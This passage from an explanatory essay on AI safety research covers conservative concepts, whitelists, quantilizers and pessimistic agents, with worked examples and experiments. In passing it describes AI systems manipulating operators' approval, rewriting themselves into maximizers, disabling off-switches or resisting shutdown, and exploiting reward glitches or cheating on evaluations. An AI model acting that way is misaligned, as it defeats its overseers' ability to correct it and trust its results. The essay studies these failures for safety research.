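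Reaching the right step doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an index of the site's topics, includes the "user maximization" principle that telling a system to optimize something that includes a user's response amounts to telling it to optimize the user. If approval raises a plan's score, the system gains by describing the nanomachine in whatever words are most likely to get approval. The fictional list's remedy is for the system to reason in concepts close to the operators' own, so that they could inspect the plan directly instead of relying on an explanation designed to make them feel they understand it.

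### Rejecting exceptional cases

Yudkowsky's other safeguard doesn't need a user. The system would apply a stricter definition of conservatism that excludes anything "exceptional", meaning the only conservative instance that has some special property the system is searching for. Suppose the system is searching for the cheapest of 900 burrito plans that pass the ordinary check, and 899 of them cost between $2 and $6 while one costs three cents. The stricter definition rules out the three-cent plan because no other plan is nearly as cheap, and whatever makes it so cheap may also make it dangerous.

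Even in this simple case, "exceptional" needs a careful definition. One plan will usually be the cheapest, so a system that rejected every plan with a uniquely low price might discard them one by one until almost none were left. "Exceptional" therefore has to mean standing out by a wide margin, and someone has to set that margin.

A harder problem is that any event the system plans is special because the system planned it. For example, only one burrito in the world is the one this system has chosen to make. If that counts as a special property, every plan is exceptional and the system can't do anything. Developers could tell it to ignore that property, but related ones would remain. The burrito might also be the only one that no human decided to cook. Ignoring every property connected with the system's involvement would be risky, because some of those properties may be what makes a plan dangerous.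 Yudkowsky mentioned this kind of problem on Arbital without offering a solution.

### Whitelisting

Conservative planning resembles a whitelist, which permits only what is on it, except that the system extends the list to similar cases. *Safety paradigm for advanced agents*, an outline of topics on Arbital, makes the connection explicit by defining a "minimal concept" as a simple one that contains the fewest whitelisted strategies.

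Yudkowsky preferred whitelists because a blacklist is more likely to fail when a system gains the ability to affect something new, which nobody would have thought to list. But whitelisting the effects of a plan is difficult. If a system paints a car pink, for example, it should let people notice rather than obscure their vision to keep its impact low. A natural rule, permitting every further effect of painting the car, would allow too much, as he pointed out in Arbital's *Low impact*, because the paint might consist of pink nanomachines that keep replicating.

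Yudkowsky considered distinguishing acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones by what is typical. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the new color, and few release replicating machines. But typical effects aren't always acceptable. If operators order a system to shut down a nuclear power plant, they want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some. Conservative plans have a similar weakness, since a system that follows the usual method also repeats the usual harm. As a fallback, Yudkowsky suggested operators might list a few permitted effects for each task. For a cancer cure, these could include people noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources.

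In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), a researcher posting as TurnTrout built a simple whitelist. The system assigns probabilities to what each nearby object is, and it incurs a penalty when its actions shift those probabilities in a way that isn't on the list. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to an object being a vase, knocks it over, and then assigns a 95% probability to the object being a heap of shards. The penalty is proportional to the 90 percentage points that moved from "vase" to "shards". The system learns which changes are allowed from examples of acceptable behavior, so nobody has to list every object it shouldn't break.

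TurnTrout tested this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where the system was rewarded for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An ordinary learning system broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the system with the whitelist finished every world without a side effect. The test shows that the method can work when the programmer has already supplied the right categories of object. TurnTrout doubted that it would work in much more capable systems.

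TurnTrout's whitelist restricts what happens to objects, whereas conservative planning restricts the method used to reach the goal. If the character in Yudkowsky's game flies the box across the room without breaking anything, the plan isn't conservative, but it may not incur a penalty under the whitelist. If the human players routinely knocked over vases as they ran, a plan that did the same could count as conservative, but the whitelist would penalize it unless the developers had also used those players' behavior to teach the whitelist which changes to allow.

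Whitelists have their own failures. TurnTrout's system was "clingy": it had an incentive to stop other people from causing changes that weren't on the list. With a large enough penalty, its easiest solution might be to put objects in protective stasis. What counts as a side effect also depends on how the system divides the world into objects. A system that avoids breaking up a tiled floor might later represent the floor as many separate tiles and no longer count removing them as a side effect. A whitelist can also miss damage that doesn't change what an object is, such as passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive.

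TurnTrout argued that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behavior, but these failures show that the argument holds only for changes the system can recognize. To recover some of the opportunities, the system could ask people to whitelist a change when its absence from the list blocks otherwise good plans. This is similar to flagging and has the same weakness, because the system may try to influence the answer. TurnTrout wanted the system to be indifferent to whether people approved the addition, and Yudkowsky wanted a system that had no preference for its programmers to whitelist an effect.

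### What the 2016 agenda leaves out

The 2016 agenda discusses harmful methods under impact measures and doesn't include conservative planning among its eight problems. In a passage TurnTrout quotes, Taylor and colleagues say that a system building a house for a homeless family should avoid destroying nearby houses for materials, but should still allow desirable later effects, such as the family's better circumstances.

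A working impact measure would catch the destroyed houses, but it might miss the nanomachine that makes a burrito, because the result is an ordinary burrito and the plan may have the lowest measured impact of any available. Yudkowsky wanted the system to consult its user in cases like this. The agenda's work on informed oversight could help the user judge the nanomachine, but the system would still need some way to recognize that it should ask about this step.

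Imitating people, another problem on the agenda, covers part of the gap, since a system that imitates a cook also adopts the cook's methods. Imitation helps less with a task that nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, where a system is most likely to need unfamiliar steps.

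## How conservative concepts relate to mild optimization

Conservative concepts and conservative plans narrow the options a system may choose from, but they don't limit how hard it searches among them. A system with a flawless concept of a burrito, ordered to put one on the table, might still try too hard. It might cook a hundred spares, all safe to eat, and lock the kitchen door, because each precaution makes it slightly more certain that a burrito will reach the table.

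Mild optimization is the problem of building a system that achieves its goal well enough and then stops. Taylor and colleagues wanted such a system to succeed "pretty well, with pretty high probability", using plans that are clever but not as clever as possible. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an order to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to raise its score in the twentieth decimal place.

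A conservative concept limits what counts as success, while mild optimization limits how hard the system searches for it. For the screwdriver learner, conservatism would shrink the range of objects that count as screwdrivers. Mild optimization would leave that range unchanged but have the system stop searching before it found the thinnest shaft and softest steel the range allows.

Taylor and colleagues pointed out that many AI systems of 2016 optimized mildly only because they were too weak to do otherwise. People had deliberately made other systems mild. Game designers limit how many moves ahead a chess program searches so that people enjoy playing it, and machine-learning researchers often stop training before a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. These fixes suit particular cases, but a general method would need a measure of how hard a system is optimizing.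 Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to penalize a system for optimizing too hard. They suggested looking for a penalty on displays of high intelligence that would lead the system to finish quickly and waste little, rather than just act less intelligently.

### Why satisficing fails

One way to make a system stop is to have it satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Bostrom suggested this for advanced AI.

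Taylor and colleagues describe operators who ask a clever system for at least 1,234,567 paper clips and have it accept any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That plan may well have more than a 99.9% chance of meeting the target, so the system accepts it, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged.

Satisficing's threshold excludes plans that achieve too little, but it still allows extreme ones. Satisficing works if the system finds an easy plan before an extreme one, but the rule doesn't control the order in which the system finds them.

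Capping the reward doesn't help either, because the system can keep raising its chance of success, as in the flooded workplace example. In the worst case Arbital describes, every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule), so a system that seeks the best plan will use all the energy it can reach.

A satisficer may also build a system that isn't a satisficer. If it can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximizer probably meets its standard for a good enough action. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, which the AI may then do with enormous effort. A useful definition of mildness therefore has to include the optimization done by anything the system creates.

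### The quantilizer's rule and its bound

To limit how hard a system optimizes, Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options (*Quantilizers*, MIRI, 2015).

A quantilizer uses a base distribution, γ, that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* (measured by base probability) and picks one of those at random in proportion to γ. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that have nonzero probability under γ.

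Every action above the cutoff becomes 1/*q* times as probable as before, and every action below it gets a probability of zero. No action is therefore more than 1/*q* times as probable as it was under γ. If *c* is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

E[*c* | quantilizer] ≤ E[*c* | γ] / *q*.

Picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

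The developers don't have to know what the cost is, because the bound covers poison, property damage and harms that nobody has thought of, provided that they are rare under γ. The bound also can't be tightened without giving up some of the score. Any rule that made one action more than 1/*q* times as probable as it is under γ would break the bound if all the cost came from that action. The highest expected score within the limit therefore comes from raising the probabilities of the best actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

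MIRI argued that the rule also deals with delegation. People told to paint a car hardly ever build a maximizer to do it, so that action has a tiny probability under γ, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/*q*.

Quantilizers grew out of work on learning concepts from examples. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor had a system learn a distribution over burritos from examples, then measured how far the burritos it made strayed from that distribution. Her unit was "bits of unnaturalness", the base-2 logarithm of the largest factor by which any burrito had become more probable. At *u* bits, the expected cost is at most 2ᵘ times that of the learned distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% has about 6.6 bits, since 2^6.6 is roughly 100. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* dates her first post on quantilizers to late September 2015, more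 than two months after the burrito post.

Taylor's burrito system had the same trouble as a concept that is too narrow. Every new way of making burritos produces some burritos that were unlikely under the old ways, even if they are harmless. A system with a tight limit on unnaturalness could be "paralyzed", able to make only burritos nearly identical to the examples. Taylor saw no clear solution, because someone would have to decide which departures from the examples are safe.

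### A filter and a million designs

A hypothetical example shows how a conservative concept and a quantilizer work together. A system can describe 1,000,000 burrito designs and is searching for a cheap one. Of these designs, 10,000 are harmful, and every harmful design is cheaper than every safe one. The conservative concept filters the designs, admitting all 990,000 safe ones and, by mistake, 10 harmful ones.

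If the system picks the cheapest design the filter admits, it is certain to do harm, because the 10 harmful designs it admitted by mistake are the cheapest ones left. Rejecting the other 99.9% of harmful designs made no difference to the result.

A system with no filter that picks at random from the cheapest 1% of all designs is also certain to do harm, because those 10,000 designs are exactly the harmful ones.

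Now suppose it picks at random from the cheapest 1% of the designs the filter admits. That is about 9,900 designs, of which 10 are harmful, so the chance of harm is about 0.1%. The table gives the chance of harm for other fractions.

| The system picks at random from | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| All designs | 1% | 0.001% |
| The cheapest 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| The cheapest 1% | 100% | 0.1% |
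| The cheapest 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| The cheapest 0.01% | 100% | 10% |
| The single cheapest | 100% | 100% |

The bound is consistent with these figures. If the cost is 1 for a harmful design and 0 for a sound one, the expected cost is the chance of harm. With the filter, a random design is harmful about 0.001% of the time, and dividing by a *q* of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1%. Without the filter, a random design is harmful 1% of the time, so the bound is 100%. The actual chance of harm equals the bound in both cases because every harmful design is among the cheapest, which is the worst case. For the single cheapest design, the bound exceeds 100% and so offers no protection.

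With a quantilizer, narrowing a conservative concept helps only if it removes a larger share of the harmful designs than of the sound ones. A maximizer that needs only one burrito loses little when the filter rejects sound designs, but a quantilizer picks at random from the cheapest designs, so having more sound ones lowers the chance of picking a harmful one. If a stricter filter admitted only 99,000 sound designs and the same 10 harmful ones, the cheapest 1% would be 990 designs and the chance of harm would rise to 1%. The filter would have to cut the harmful designs from 10 to 1 to bring that chance back to 0.1%.

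The number of options also matters. In the earlier sandwich example, a loose concept included 900 good sandwiches and one toxic one, which was the cheapest. The cheapest 1% is about nine sandwiches, so a quantilizer would still serve the toxic one about 11% of the time.

### When a search supplies the candidates

The 0.1% figure assumes that the system draws from all the admitted designs without favoring the filter's mistakes. A real system couldn't list every design, so some other process would have to suggest candidates. Suppose a search program looks for unusually cheap designs that pass the filter and returns 1,000, including all 10 harmful ones. If those 10 are the cheapest, they make up the entire cheapest 1%, and the system is certain to do harm even though it follows the same rule as before.

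The bound still holds, but the base distribution has changed. One candidate in 100 is now harmful instead of one in 100,000, so the bound rises to 100% (1% divided by 0.01). Developers who had measured the filter's error rate on ordinary designs would have no warning of this. Even a very simple search program could cause the problem, as long as low prices lead it toward the filter's mistakes.

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a related weakness in Taylor's measure of unnaturalness. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in all food, and every example burrito comes from that time. The system learns that burritos contain this much carbon-14. When the level later falls, ordinary burritos no longer resemble the examples, so the operators give the system more options. Some of the example burritos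 had bits of tin foil in them, so the system has also learned that the amount of metal can vary. It can now fill burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon-12 atoms, which raises the share of carbon-14 and makes the burritos count as more natural.

Taylor replied that a burrito full of machines should itself look very unnatural. Armstrong agreed that it would look fairly unnatural, but said the measure didn't rule it out, whereas it did rule out every normal burrito. He called the example contrived and said he should perhaps have picked a better one. But he was still right more generally that when the training examples share an accidental feature, a powerful search for burritos that fit the measure can reproduce that feature, even though ordinary methods may not.

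### Other limits of quantilizers

Taylor and colleagues thought the main difficulty was choosing the base distribution. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the task. Such a distribution is plausible for making lunch but much less so for curing cancer. If a plan drawn from what people would try has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a cure, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a billion to be likely to find it, and the bound then allows an expected cost up to a billion times that of the base distribution. Arbital describes a similar problem in the long run. If good long-term outcomes are currently very improbable, a quantilizer may avoid bringing them about.

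Repeated choices weaken the bound too. At a 0.1% chance of harm per burrito, a system that makes 1,000 burritos has about a 63% chance of making at least one harmful one. The bound weakens faster if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Picking from the top 1% twice can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as probable as before, and each further choice multiplies that factor by 100.

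Taylor's example is an AI that buys or sells one share of stock every minute. The base distribution is a coin flip, so even a system that fully controls each trade makes its chosen action only twice as probable as the coin flip does. But over a million minutes, the system can produce any sequence of trades. If another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs them as a program, the system could write a dangerous program one trade at a time. Quantilizing the whole sequence as a single choice would prevent this, but the system would then have to evaluate entire sequences in advance.

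The bound also covers costs but not benefits. Taylor noted in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* that any burrito may change the course of history, for better or worse, through long chains of small effects. These good and bad effects roughly cancel under the base distribution, but a system that could foresee them would need only one bit of unnaturalness, or a *q* of 50%, to keep only the burritos with bad effects. A commenter made the same criticism in terms of overall value, noting that there is no limit to how much worse a quantilizer can do than a random choice from the base distribution. The commenter still thought the idea was excellent because it aims to avoid rare, enormous losses. LessWrong describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

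### Whether either tool could replace the other

Taylor and colleagues grouped conservative concepts with impact measures and mild optimization as aids to failing gracefully. They thought a superintelligent system with all three properties would be much easier to use safely than one that tried to literally maximize an objective. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor instead presented conservative concepts as the response to edge cases and put mild optimization and impact measures under negative side effects. Her example of a side effect is a robot that has a 99.9% chance of making a sandwich and could raise it to 99.9999% by keeping people from switching it off. On Arbital, all three are separate open problems within task-directed AI.

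Taylor's division is sensible for explaining the problems, since it sorts them by what can go wrong. But it understates how much mild optimization can help with edge cases. The 10 designs that the filter missed are edge cases, and searching less hard reduced the chance of building one from 100% to 0.1%.

Mild optimization couldn't replace the filter. Without the filter, 1% of the designs are harmful, so even a completely random choice does harm 1% of the time, and no value of *q* lowers that rate. The filter could replace mild optimization only if it made no mistakes among the cheapest designs, and even a perfect filter for burritos would do nothing about the locked kitchen door.

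Conservative concepts and mild optimization may not be separate problems. A quantilizer is safe only if harmful actions are rare under its base distribution, and the purpose of a conservative concept is largely to learn what is ordinary from examples. If the base distribution γ already reflects what people cook, poisoned burritos are rare from the start and a separate filter adds less. Learning how to choose a good base distribution would therefore be considerable progress on conservative concepts.

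Conservative concepts help mild optimization less than mild optimization helps them. A concept only sorts options into positive and negative, but a quantilizer also needs a probability for each option. Treating all positive instances as equally probable brings back the earlier problem of how to count them.

Training the filter and the base distribution on the same examples can also give them the same blind spots. If both learn from the same burritos, using a model of the world that doesn't represent isotopes, both will miss iodine-131. The calculation for the million designs assumes that the filter removes nearly all the harmful designs that the base distribution leaves in, which is less likely when the two share blind spots.

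Mild optimization supports impact measures in much the same way. Arbital points out that a system with an impact penalty may try as hard as it can to reduce its impact to zero, which could have strange results and would put great pressure on any flaw in the measure. A milder system gets its impact fairly low and stops there. Arbital still advises making each part as safe as possible on its own, then designing the rest as if that part were flawed.

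### Tests in games with glitches

Taylor and colleagues proposed a way to test mild optimization in practice. Researchers would build environments like classic Atari games, with glitches that a particularly clever sequence of actions could exploit. They would compare methods by whether a system gets a high score without using the glitches, and look for methods likely to work beyond those games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ran a test of this general kind. One of his three tasks was the Atari game Video Pinball, in which a player can keep the ball bouncing between two bumpers by nudging the table. The system received only the game's score, while Carey's measure of true performance subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped this way. In the other two tasks, he rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to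 reach a finish line, and a one-legged robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to hop forward.

He wrote true performance as

*U*\* = *U* + *I*,

where *U* is the reward the system sees and *I* is everything the designer left unstated. People demonstrated each task, and he assumed that their average for *I* was no worse than −*k*. Carey gave the reasoning in an earlier post, *When to use quantilization*. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves. If *I* is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected *U* minus *k*/*q*.

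The pinball game shows a limit of that guarantee. Suppose people trap the ball in 1% of their games, and those games have the highest scores. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% would then trap the ball every time. To avoid this, it needs enough high-scoring games in which the ball isn't trapped, just as the burrito system needed sound designs among the cheap ones.

Carey trained his quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring demonstrations. He compared them with systems that imitated all the demonstrations and with systems that maximized the visible reward. The maximizers exploited the reward in all three tasks and performed badly, worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the car and on Video Pinball. Carey wrote in his abstract that quantilization outperformed the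 baselines on these tasks, which is more favorable than his detailed results.

Of the three, the guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, because trapping the ball could only lower the true score. Carey noted that his systems learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the distribution in the theory. He also proved that the advantage depends on the sign of *I*, which is what the designer left out. If *I* can be hugely positive as well as negative, plain imitation has the best guarantee.

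Carey's experiment is some evidence that searching less hard prevents the worst exploitation, though imitation prevented it too. It doesn't show that a method would cope with glitches its designers hadn't found, because Carey knew about the bumper trick in advance and could subtract a penalty for it.

Researchers who evaluate current systems don't have that advantage. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in June 2026 how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The figures varied with how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR didn't consider them robust. Researchers running a glitch test would face the same choice about scoring. They would have to report how often a system used a glitch separately from how well it played, because a system that cheated skillfully could otherwise get the same score as a mediocre one that played honestly.

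### Learned reward models

Researchers can study the same problem in a more practical setting with language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to choose among another model's answers or to train that model. An answer can score well because the reward model made a mistake.

A common method, best-of-*n* sampling, draws *n* answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than *n* times as probable as in a single draw, so the method satisfies the quantilizer's bound with *q* = 1/*n*. If the burrito system likewise drew 100 admitted designs at random and built the cheapest, its chance of harm would again be about 0.1%, and it wouldn't have to rank all 990,010 designs.

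In "Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?" (2025), Audrey Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-*n* can work well with a suitable *n* but exploits the reward model's errors when *n* is large. They designed an alternative that is pessimistic about uncertain rewards, and proved that its performance doesn't fall as it draws more answers.

Other developers train the language model itself and penalize it for moving away from a reference model. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between each action's new probability and its probability under the reference model. In "Correlated Proxies" (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued instead for the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the average of the ratio itself. They applied it to how often a system reaches each situation and what it does there. In four settings, including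 training on human feedback, it did more to prevent systems from exploiting a faulty reward.

The difference between the two penalties matters most for rare actions. Suppose the reference model would take some action once in a billion times, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The action adds only about 0.16 to the usual penalty but about 100,000 to the chi-squared one. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% could raise the probability to at most one in ten million. Like a quantilizer, a system trained with either penalty stays close to a reference model, so that model has to behave acceptably in the first place.

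## Later work that took up parts of the idea

Yudkowsky suggested three ways to make progress on the problems in his list: trying examples in the machine learning of the day, building a toy model in the hope of observing something experts hadn't predicted, and working out mathematically what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. Over the next few years, researchers used all three on questions close to conservative concepts. But the five closest papers, published between 2017 and 2023, cite neither the 2016 agenda nor Arbital's page, even though two of their authors, Christiano and Armstrong, had debated the burrito example used to illustrate the problem. In most of these papers, the system is cautious about what it does or how much reward it expects, and there is little discussion of which objects belong to a category.

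### Classifiers that can decline to answer

The exception is *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest between defenders, who build a classifier for pictures of birds and bicycles, and attackers, who try to fool it. Christiano and Goodfellow were co-authors.

The classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, it must correctly label every picture in an ordinary set, except that it may abstain on up to 20% of them. It may abstain on anything an attacker submits, but a single confident mistake breaks the defense. The first classifier to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

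Most earlier research had limited attackers to small changes in an existing picture, as with the panda. In this contest, attackers could submit any picture, and they could study the classifier's code and trained weights first. A new picture has no original label, so at least three people would judge each one. A picture counted only if they all agreed that it was definitely a bird or definitely a bicycle.

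These rules reward the same kind of caution as the strict sandwich concept. However, because the judges must agree, the rules leave out the case that matters most for conservative concepts. If an attacker finds a patch of static that the classifier confidently labels a bird, the defense survives, because no judge would call the static a bicycle. A system that used the winning classifier to make a picture of a bird could then produce that static. Yudkowsky's molecular smiles are a problem of this kind, because they aren't clear examples of a rival category.

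Brown and colleagues proposed a contest but reported no results from it. They also planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks. They showed that success in the warm-up would prove little, because they stopped two of the attacks by adding random noise to each picture and hiding how confident the classifier was, without improving its concept of a bird.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

The agenda's section on conservative concepts opens with Stuart Russell's warning about unconstrained variables. The following year, Russell co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a paper about variables that a designer forgets. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize.

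They propose that the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behavior in the surroundings they had in mind. In simplified form,

P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × *w* · φ(*v*)),

where *v* is the list of weights Alice wrote, *w* is a list that would express what she really wants, and β is how good a designer the robot takes her to be. The term φ(*v*) describes the robot's average path when it follows *v* in the training surroundings, for example how many squares of grass it crosses. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible *w*.

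If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ(*v*) is zero whatever Alice writes, so the lava weight in *w* has no effect on the formula. The robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It does learn about grass, because Alice's choice of grass weight changed how the robot behaved.

The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it can cross 5 squares of lava or go around on 15 squares of dirt, and each square of dirt costs it 1 point. It assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −20, 0 or +20 points. The average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava. A robot that plans for the worst case counts the lava as −100 points and the detour as −15, so it goes around.

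Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a cautious robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. When the robot's sensors identified each type of terrain directly, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the reward function it was given literally could drive straight through. In another version, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified as the target.

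In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava and saw each square as 50 numbers. It still avoided lava when Alice's rewards were a direct function of those numbers. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. As with iodine-131, caution helps much less when the description leaves out the difference that matters.

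The robot learns from a written goal rather than from examples, and it is cautious about its estimate of the reward. The effect is still close to what Yudkowsky wanted, because the robot avoids a danger that nobody mentioned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out the same kind of drawback, which is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be important.

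Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because rewards have no natural zero. The robot did best when it compared each option with its average behavior in training. This led it to act much as it had before when it was unsure, which makes its plans conservative in roughly Yudkowsky's sense.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on this method by having designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The system then combines these functions. Each added environment can help determine weights that the others left uncertain, but only for terrain that the designers thought to include.

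### From conservative concepts to conservative actions

From 2019 onward, several researchers used the word "conservative" to describe how a system acts. The strongest mathematical result is in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which describes an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent considers many models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, and follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

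An agent this pessimistic rarely tries anything new, so it also has a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. The agent is more likely to defer to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor might get much more reward than its own cautious plan would, and it always defers when all its own plans have a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls toward zero.

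Their safety guarantee concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a burrito with botulinum toxin leaving the kitchen. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The number *c* compares that probability with the one it gives to a second model, which is identical except that all reward stops forever once *E* happens.

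The proof depends on that second model. Until *E* happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the second one. If β is high enough, it stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses a different plan or turns to its mentor. This works without anyone telling the agent that *E* is bad or describing *E* to it.

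With invented figures of 1% for *w* and 0.1% for *c*, their product is 0.00001. At β = 95%, the formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. To be 99% sure that the agent won't cause *E*, the designers would need a β of 99.99999%. If the mentor acted alone for a while first, the agent's confidence in the true model, *w*, might rise to 90%, and a β of 99.9991% would be enough.

The value of *c* differs for each event, which helps with the problem that every step of a plan is new when described in enough detail. An agent that favors simple models would give a tiny probability to a disaster model built around such a specific event, and might never consider it. But this also weakens the protection against real disasters that take a long time to describe. Simplicity again depends on the language the agent uses.

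The theorem covers only first occurrences. If the mentor once serves a poisoned burrito, the theorem no longer rules out the agent serving another. A pessimistic agent can also behave differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time at any level of pessimism. Computation is the main obstacle to using the agent, which is practical only with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter hoped that approximations would keep some of its properties.

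Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted a system to protect people's ability to correct it later. Alexander Turner is the researcher who posted the whitelist under the name TurnTrout. He had quoted the 2016 agenda in that post, but the paper doesn't cite it. The system gets a main goal and a set of other goals, which can be random. Before each action *a*, it estimates how well it could pursue each of the other goals after taking that action and after doing nothing. Its adjusted reward is

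*R*(*a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing),

where *R* is the reward for the main goal, *Q*ᵢ is how well the system could still do on goal *i*, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are three other goals, and the system could score 10, 8 and 2 on them if it did nothing. Breaking a vase would lower the second score to 3. The total change is 5 out of 20, so with λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty for breaking the vase is about 0.17. The system walks around the vase unless breaking it gains more than that.

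The formula also penalizes increases. If the system were about to be shut down, disabling the off-switch would greatly increase how well it could do on almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage doing so.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning system failed in three of them, by pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, bumping into a person, and disabling its off-switch. The full method used 30 randomly generated goals and succeeded in all five worlds. A simpler version, which couldn't plan several steps ahead, needed only five goals to prevent side effects, but it still disabled the off-switch and never reached its goal when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues called it surprising that random goals worked, which makes this the clearest case of researchers learning something from a toy model in the way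 Yudkowsky had hoped.

This kind of conservatism is further from the burrito problem than the pessimistic agent is. It would discourage a system from taking over a restaurant, because that changes what the system could do afterward. It would treat a poisoned burrito like a safe one unless some of the other goals depended on the person who eats it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also works in more complex environments, but it still measures how an action changes what the system could do afterward.

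In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, Steven Byrnes wanted an AI to behave like a good human assistant. When confused or torn, such an assistant does only what seems clearly good in every respect, or stops and asks. Byrnes doesn't mention the agenda or Arbital, and names Armstrong's later work as the related idea.

He has in mind an AI that resembles the human neocortex, the outer part of the brain, as he understands it. It assembles each plan from smaller ideas it has used before. The whole plan is always new, so the AI can predict reward only for its parts and has to combine those predictions. The AI is "conflicted" when one part of a plan looks very good and another looks very bad. Byrnes's cautious rule is to value a plan by its worst part, so that every part has a veto. An invented example shows how much the rule matters:

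| Plan | Predicted reward of each part | Worst part | Average | Best part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook lunch | lunch 6, shopping 1, cooking 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Build lunch with nanomachines | lunch 6, no waiting 9, self-copying machines −3 | −3 | 4 | 9 |

An AI that used the average or the best part would build the nanomachines, and one that used the worst part would cook.

The veto works only if the AI already has some aversion to part of the plan. An AI that has never formed an opinion about self-copying machines wouldn't veto them. The plan to buy a billion cans of paint one at a time would also pass, since no single purchase looks bad. Byrnes thought developers could also detect confusion, which is closer to detecting unfamiliarity, but he wasn't sure what the AI should do next. He called the post's ideas half-baked and recognized that someone would have to set the veto threshold, and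 that a bad choice could leave the AI unable to act or let important problems through.

Three of these proposals judge a plan by its worst case. The Lavaland robot uses whichever of several reward functions scores the plan lowest, the pessimistic agent uses whichever of several world-models predicts the worst result, and Byrnes's AI judges the plan by its worst part. This approach is close to the 2016 suggestion of accepting only unambiguous positives, and it shares the weakness that the result depends on which possibilities the system considers.

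### Extending a concept instead of narrowing it

Armstrong later worked on nearly the opposite approach. He wanted a system to work out what a concept should mean in unfamiliar cases, rather than leave those cases out of it.

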